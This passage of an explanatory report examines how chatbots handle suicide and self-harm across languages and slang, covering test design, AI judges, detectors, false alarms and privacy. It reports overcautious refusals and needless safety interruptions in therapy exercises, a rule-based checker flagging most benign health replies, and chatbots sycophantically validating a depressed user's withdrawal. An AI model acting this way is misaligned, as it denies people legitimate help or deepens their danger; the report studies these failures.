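The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first bracket describes the AI model, where *θ* is its general safety and *δ* adjusts that for the language. The second bracket describes the test, where *β* is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, *γ* is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and *τ* is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language. The term *α* is how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

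Researchers can use high *τ* values to identify translations to check. Among the prompts with the highest values, they found six severe mistranslations, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found notable problems in 11%. Bad translations produced some extreme results, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*.

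The English originals had problems too. A model rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, although the dataset presents them all as attempts to get harmful replies. One prompt asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and a model that refused to answer it would have been scored as safe.

### Judges that can't read the reply

Researchers often use a language model to grade replies because human graders are slow and expensive. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that did this in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language, but some checked only a few of the languages they used. One built a judge for conversations in five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English, where the check was least needed.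 Eight papers reported no check, and three of those graded replies in low-resource languages.

Fifteen papers relied on a single family of judge models. The review cites earlier work in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than human raters when those raters disagreed with each other, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. In a safety test, that bias could hide failures in the languages where researchers most expect them. However, most of the 33 papers were about tasks such as translation and summarization, and none was about self-harm.

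Simple agreement rates can make a poor judge look good, because most replies in a safety test are safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing observed agreement (*p*ₒ) with the agreement expected by chance (*p*ₑ):

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose a judge and a native speaker each call 5% of replies unsafe and agree on 93% of all replies. Chance alone would give 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% agreement, so κ is only about 0.26. The judge catches 30% of the replies that the native speaker calls unsafe.

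Bilingual reviewers checked a sample of GPT-4o's safety judgements for *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, and their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was about 0.64. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed more closely with human graders, at 0.80 or above, but those graders were two of the paper's own authors, who used Google Translate for many of the replies. The review describes another study, which measured how consistently models judged across 25 languages. The average score, on a related kappa, was about 0.3, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved consistency.

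Automated judges can also be unreliable in high-resource languages. In the joint government exercise, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, a high-resource language, and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the judge had approved a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. This is a serious weakness for self-harm tests because chatbots increasingly combine helpful and harmful material in one reply.

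### Controls for a fair test

Comparing languages requires the same controls as comparing slang with plain English, starting with native speakers who confirm that both versions of a message have the same meaning and severity. Translations can also be checked afterwards. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), researchers scored the translations automatically, had native speakers rate 50 prompts per language, and translated the replies back into English to grade them again. The differences between languages remained, so poor translation was an unlikely cause.

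Asking the model to restate each message, as in the slang comparison, would show whether it had understood. Graders should also record garbled replies, refusals and unsafe answers separately. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) likewise advises interpreting refusal separately from unsafe compliance.

Researchers should then run every message through both the bare model and the app. If *A* is the percentage of safe replies in the app and *B* the percentage from the bare model, in English (E) and another language (L), then:

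gap added by the app = (*A*ᴱ − *A*ᴸ) − (*B*ᴱ − *B*ᴸ)

Suppose the bare model replies safely to 90% of messages in English and 80% in Khmer, while the app replies safely to 98% and 82%. The app is safer in both languages, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 16, probably because the app's protections work better in English. Only the original 10 points could come from the model's training, and some of those may instead come from the model misunderstanding messages or from a conflict with helpfulness.

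Native speakers need to grade at least a sample of replies in every language, without knowing which route produced them. Each message should also be run several times, because Zhang and colleagues found models less consistent in low-resource languages. Suitable prompts are still lacking. According to Zhang and colleagues, no existing multilingual safety dataset is written by native speakers, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous requests.

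## What would broaden the protection, and at what cost?

More varied training data could help chatbots recognize slang and distress in other languages, and assessing whole conversations could help them detect hints. The published evidence for both remedies comes mostly from simulations, labelled posts and companies' tests of their own products. Both remedies would make chatbots react to more people who are in no danger, and a clumsy reaction can drive away someone who needs help.

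### Vocabulary from the people who use it

Many word lists about suicide come from clinical sources. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on software for online counselling, describes a lexicon in which Grimland and colleagues sorted more than 4,000 phrases into 20 categories. They drew on psychological theory and on questionnaires about depression, suicidal behaviour and the feeling of being a burden, and intended the lexicon as vocabulary for training language models. It should cover far more expressions of despair than a simple keyword filter, but theories of suicide cannot predict the new slang a group of teenagers will use for self-injury.

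Translating an existing list doesn't solve this problem because, like machine-translated training data, a translated list misses euphemisms that began in another language. *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (2024), for example, uses software to translate 50 mostly direct English words and phrases that O'Dea and colleagues published in 2015.

People with lived experience, young people and native speakers could supply the missing terms and explain when each one is harmless. A developer would need to ask many of them, because members of the same group disagree. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), a study of how young people judge toxic language, older and female participants generally saw more risk in a remark than younger and male participants did. The study did not cover self-harm, but judgements of self-injury slang may vary in the same way.

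The closest measured results come from Yu and colleagues, who improved a filter by training it on data that included young people's real chats, and Raihan and colleagues, who improved models by training them on posts by native writers. Both teams tested on data from the same sources as the training data, so the improvement might be smaller on data from other sources.

A developer also needs harmless examples of every new term, so that a model doesn't learn to treat the word itself as a sign of self-harm. The emoji guide in *Just a Scratch*, for instance, recorded both casual and serious uses.

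Any such collection starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. To find out how quickly, a developer could train a model on terms collected up to June, then test it on terms that appeared in each later month. How fast the score fell would show how often to refresh the data. A small filter is much quicker to retrain than a large model, so the developer could add new terms to the filter first.

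Stamatis and colleagues found that OpenAI's recent models, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 already get perfect scores on the SimpleSafetyTests prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, so those prompts would not show any improvement.

### What clinicians contributed to ChatGPT

OpenAI used expert input on a large scale when it updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It had first written detailed guides to sensitive conversations that described good and bad replies, and asked outside experts to review its definitions and policies. It then trained the model and measured the results. It also revised the Model Spec so that models are meant to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide or self-harm.

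Clinicians who reviewed 630 replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated model complied with OpenAI's guidelines 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. The second comparison is better evidence of the update's effect, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in many other ways, but it can't separate the clinicians' contribution from the other changes in the update.

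OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65% less common in real use. Like its estimate of users at risk, this figure may leave out conversations with slang that its tools do not detect. The company gave no results by language or by how openly people expressed distress. Its clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their judgements, so even training data written by experts will contain conflicting ideas of a good reply.

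### Rules that clinicians can inspect

Training on clinicians' answers leaves their reasoning hidden inside the model. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried to keep it visible. Their team drafted four rules for chatbot replies, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalized them:

- If the user is in crisis, or the conversation concerns self-harm other than disordered eating, the reply must include a recognized crisis service.
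- If the problem is moderate or worse, the reply must refer the user to a licensed professional.
- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for taking any medication it names.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numerical target or approve of the behaviour, but it may always validate the person's feelings.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers 16 factual questions about the user's message and the chatbot's reply. Ordinary software overrides one of the answers by searching the reply for the US numbers 988 and 911. It then applies the rules to the 16 answers, and the same answers always produce the same decision. If a reply breaks a rule, the system either adds a line recommending professional help or replaces the whole reply.

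Clinicians can trace every decision to particular facts and a particular rule, so they can see what to correct. In a pilot, for instance, the trainees agreed least about when a reply needed a crisis service. One self-injury message showed that the rule did not specify whether "self-harm" included injury without suicidal intent. One trainee decided that it did, and the team changed the rule.

Splitting the decision into facts also prevented an odd mistake. When the researchers gave Llama the rules and asked it to judge each reply, it ruled that 55 of the 65 replies that already named a crisis service still needed to add one. When asked only whether those 55 replies named a crisis service, it answered yes for 54. But the simpler method raised false crisis alarms in only 28% of the cases that did not need a crisis service, compared with 48% for the rule-based system.

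The rule-based system was far too cautious on 500 health-related prompts from an over-refusal test. The table shows how it handled the replies after the team revised the rules and reworded the factual questions.

| Outcome | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 56 | 11.2% |
| Referral added | 364 | 72.8% |
| Reply replaced | 80 | 16.0% |

Before the revision, the system had replaced 6% of replies. The increase came mainly from the new wording of the questions, not the clinicians' rule changes. The new wording made Llama leave more facts undetermined, and the system treats an undetermined fact as dangerous. If it had treated those facts as harmless, it would have replaced 24 replies instead of 80. Sending every uncertain case to a person would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500. The trainees saw the drawbacks of the cautious setting and chose to keep it, but Lyu and colleagues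 say the system is not ready for users.

Clear rules do not solve the recognition problem, because a language model still supplies 15 of the 16 facts. If Llama mistakes a coded term for an everyday word, it may classify the message as unrelated to self-harm with high confidence. The cautious setting helps only when the model's answer is uncertain. The system also accepts only US services and examines one message at a time, so it would probably miss a risk that emerges over several messages.

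### How weak signs add up

A person may mention poor sleep on Monday, a cancelled trip on Wednesday and a sense of being in the way on Friday. None of these remarks means much alone. To combine them, a monitor can start with the odds that any user is at risk and multiply by the strength of each sign:

odds after *n* signs = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

*L* is how many times more common a sign is among people at risk than among everyone else. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk, as in OpenAI's weekly estimate, and *L* is 3 for each sign. The odds that a user who shows two signs is at risk are then 0.0015 × 3 × 3 = 0.0135, or a probability of about 1.3%.

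| Signs so far | Probability of risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.45% |
| 2 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 27% |

This can work even if the system doesn't recognize a crucial word. A slang term the system can't interpret has an *L* of about 1, so it leaves the estimate about the same, and the other signs still raise it. Reassuring details have an *L* below 1 and lower the estimate.

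The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but they rarely are. A new parent may sleep badly, skip meals and cancel plans for one harmless reason, the baby, so multiplying by three for each sign would greatly exaggerate the danger. A model that understands the conversation should recognize this shared cause. Most current models have the opposite problem, since Peart and colleagues found that they responded less well when signs of distress were spread out.

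In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to make better use of earlier context. For serious risks that emerge over several chats, a separate model now writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT can consult later. In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate conversations. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

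OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after the change. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, leaving a failure rate of 40% or 10%. The work also focused on acute danger, so the improvement may not extend to distress that falls short of a crisis. GPT-5.5 still did badly on Peart and colleagues' scattered signs a month or two later, although it was tested without ChatGPT's system prompt.

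### Risk that builds over several turns

A chatbot's own replies can also become more harmful during a conversation. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, a test of how this happens. It used 30 types of simulated user, each pairing one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six things a user might want, such as reassurance or approval for a risky action. Each type had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total, and each conversation lasted up to ten turns.

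In SIM-VAIL, a language model scored every turn on 13 measures of risk, meaning concerning behaviour by the chatbot rather than danger to the user. SIM-VAIL therefore tested whether a problem can develop without being visible in any single reply, not whether monitoring a conversation detects suicidal people.

Concerning behaviour generally increased as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis and more gradually with those who had depression. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, while others deteriorated after the first turn, worsened steadily, or worsened and then recovered. The researchers describe a loop that can develop when a depressed user expresses hopelessness and self-blame. The chatbot calls the user's withdrawal understandable, the user feels heard but withdraws further, and the chatbot keeps validating the resignation, though each reply might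 look kind on its own.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved best and Grok 4 worst. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played most or all of the simulated users, which might have made its own conversations unusual. These users had instructions to probe for weaknesses, so some of the increase may reflect users pushing harder over time. Two judge models gave similar scores, but the psychiatrist who checked the scoring was one of the researchers. All nine chatbots now have newer versions.

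The study also found that reducing one kind of harm can increase another. A chatbot that becomes warmer to avoid dismissing someone may encourage dependence, while one that keeps its distance may seem cold. Developers who use whole conversations to detect risk therefore still have to decide what the chatbot should do next.

### When caution feels like abandonment

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked people in the United States about chatbots that refused or redirected them. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health workers, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the workers.

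Some users described a refusal as a sudden loss of support. One felt ashamed when a chatbot suggested she had raised something inappropriate. Another said being refused was like losing a friend. A man received a warning about medical advice after a remark about ageing and alcohol, and began to wonder what the company would do with his information. Gentler redirections could be worse for experienced users, who recognized the stock phrases but found it harder to tell what had triggered them.

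Referrals also caused difficulties. One woman avoided 988 because she feared a visit from the police, and said the line had once checked her location. But another user, who was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, later decided the advice was right. He could follow it because he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

The professionals generally defended referrals because they considered a chatbot's judgement too unpredictable for a crisis. One, however, said a bare phone number might feel like "the AI is hanging up on them". Both groups wanted chatbots to ask what a person meant before refusing, and to blame the system's limits instead of the user. One professional suggested letting the person choose between a phone line and a text line, because even a small choice can restore some sense of control.

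Six users can show how a refusal may hurt, but they are too few to show how often it does. The survey doesn't establish this either, because only 13 of its 32 users had experienced a refusal and the researchers took many of its example scenarios from online complaints. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users and professionals rated the short-term effects of refusals at 3.5 and the long-term effects at 4.1, both close to neutral.

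Judd, Vaz and colleagues measured withdrawal more directly in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. In July 2025, 43 clinicians and trainees played five fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client revealed, one at a time, seven risk factors such as hopelessness, a stressful event or past self-injury. The clinicians then labelled the model's 829 replies.

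The replies nearly always expressed empathy, but only 14% invited the person to say more. Invitations became rarer as the risk factors accumulated. After a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% at the first turn and 0.8% at the seventh. Over the same turns, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk. A better detector would not have fixed this failure in how the model responded, and might have made invitations become rarer sooner.

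### After a person says no

Newer chatbots seem much more willing to keep talking, but many stop mentioning outside help. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each one, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject to medieval history.

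Every chatbot recommended outside help, and 99.7% of conversations included a recommendation in the first reply. The researchers then counted how many of the user's refusals each chatbot answered with another recommendation before it gave a reply without one. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 9.94. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support.

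A chatbot with a low referral count may still have responded to the danger. After the subject changed to history, the four Claude models rarely recommended outside help but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini kept repeating its recommendation but asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies. Just over half of all conversations included another referral during this phase, so some chatbots that had stopped recommending help later started again.

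Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2%) asked why the person had refused it. Someone who fears the police needs a different answer from someone who can't afford therapy or thinks that friends would be better off not knowing. Suicide prevention courses for the public teach people to ask about such barriers, and a chatbot could do the same without repeatedly giving a phone number.

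The test used explicit disclosures in English and no system prompts, so the companies' apps may behave differently. Nobody yet knows how much it helps to repeat a recommendation. A person who receives the same one ten times might eventually accept it or might close the app.

People with more serious conditions may also be less willing to accept a referral. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. The more acute their condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. Most were already receiving clinical care, and their most common reason for using AI was to avoid burdening others. Telling such a person to find a therapist doesn't address their reluctance to burden others. A chatbot could instead ask whether they have told their current therapist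 and what makes that difficult.

Their preferences should not decide the matter alone, because people can resist help that would benefit them. Participants who had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year also reported more harmful behaviour by AI and more reliance on it than the others. Overall, participants valued honesty above warmth, which suggests that a chatbot can be frank about danger and its own limits.

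### Safety habits in a therapy exercise

Safety responses can also interrupt treatment. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure therapy, a trauma treatment in which a patient recounts a frightening memory in detail and learns that the distress is bearable. The models often cut this process short by directing the patient's attention to the room, promising the patient that they were safe, or recommending a crisis line. One model sometimes treated a remembered event as a current emergency.

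The researchers also took 29 ordinary exercises in which a client learns to question a harsh thought, and added expressions of severe distress, such as thoughts of self-harm. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, completed only 71% of the altered exercises, compared with 92% of the ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually finished but often added a safety check. Qwen 3.5 122B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were almost unaffected, so a model can evidently continue the exercise after a mention of self-harm.

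The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. The researchers had no copies of the models without safety training, so they could not show that safety training caused the interruptions. Language models did all the scoring and disagreed considerably about what was therapeutically appropriate. Only six of the trauma scenarios involved imminent risk, and the paper gives two different scores for Sonnet 4.6 on them. Many clinicians would also want a safety check after a client mentioned self-harm, even if it interrupted the exercise.

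The findings apply mainly to chatbots that conduct structured therapy. Someone who describes a traumatic memory to ChatGPT with no therapist involved may well need help calming down. A safeguard that responds only to distress can't distinguish this situation from structured therapy, which is another reason to consider the whole conversation.

### Most alarms would be false

Because few users are at risk, most of a detector's alarms are false, as in the earlier example with a million users. If *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags, then:

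share of flags that are right = *s* × *p* / [*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)]

A hypothetical detector catches 90% of people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 150 of whom (0.15%) are at risk, it would flag 135 people correctly and about 999 wrongly, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

Suppose the developer adds slang and hints to the training data, which raises the detection rate to 95% but also doubles the false-alarm rate to 2%. The detector now finds seven or eight more people at risk and wrongly flags about 1,000 more users, or about 133 more false alarms for each additional person found. Fewer than 7% of its flags are correct.

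Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, and the errors are independent, it has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of raising at least one false alarm in 100 harmless messages. A system that assesses the whole conversation needs to weigh later messages against an early alarm instead of treating the first alarm as final.

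A second check can remove many of the false flags. If it confirms 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, about 122 people at risk and 100 others remain flagged, so 55% of the flags are right. However, 13 or 14 more people at risk go undetected. The second check will help less if it fails on the same slang as the first.

Asking the user is often the simplest second check. A chatbot can respond to the first flag with a caring question and take stronger action only if the answer shows clearer signs of risk. In the earlier example, such a question was worthwhile at a 0.5% probability of risk, and 12% is far above that. But 12% is much too low to justify ending the conversation or contacting someone without the user's permission.

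### Monitoring people and publishing their words

Monitoring whole conversations involves examining, and sometimes storing, what people reveal when they are most vulnerable. With the invented detector, a company that saved a note about every flagged user would hold notes on about 999 people who were not at risk, and a mistaken note could affect how the chatbot treated them in later chats. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, but its announcement does not specify how long. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

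People also confide in chatbots because the conversation feels private. If they learn that their messages are being scanned for signs of suicide, some may say less or adopt coded language, as people did on social media. The monitoring would then make detection harder. Companies could reduce this risk by explaining the system before a crisis, letting users read and correct any stored note, and deleting notes quickly.

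Publishing a current list of coded terms could lead newcomers to harmful groups and show members which words to replace. *LSL* prints its whole list of 50 terms, but this reveals little because most of them are direct. If a company keeps its list secret, however, nobody outside the company can check whether it is out of date or treats one group's ordinary slang as a warning sign.

An independent body could hold the terms and let approved researchers test models with them. It could publish the terms' age, the languages they cover and the failure rates for different types of coded language, but not the terms themselves. The people who supplied the terms should have a say in how companies use them, because a word someone shares to improve a chatbot's replies could also help a platform remove their friends' posts.
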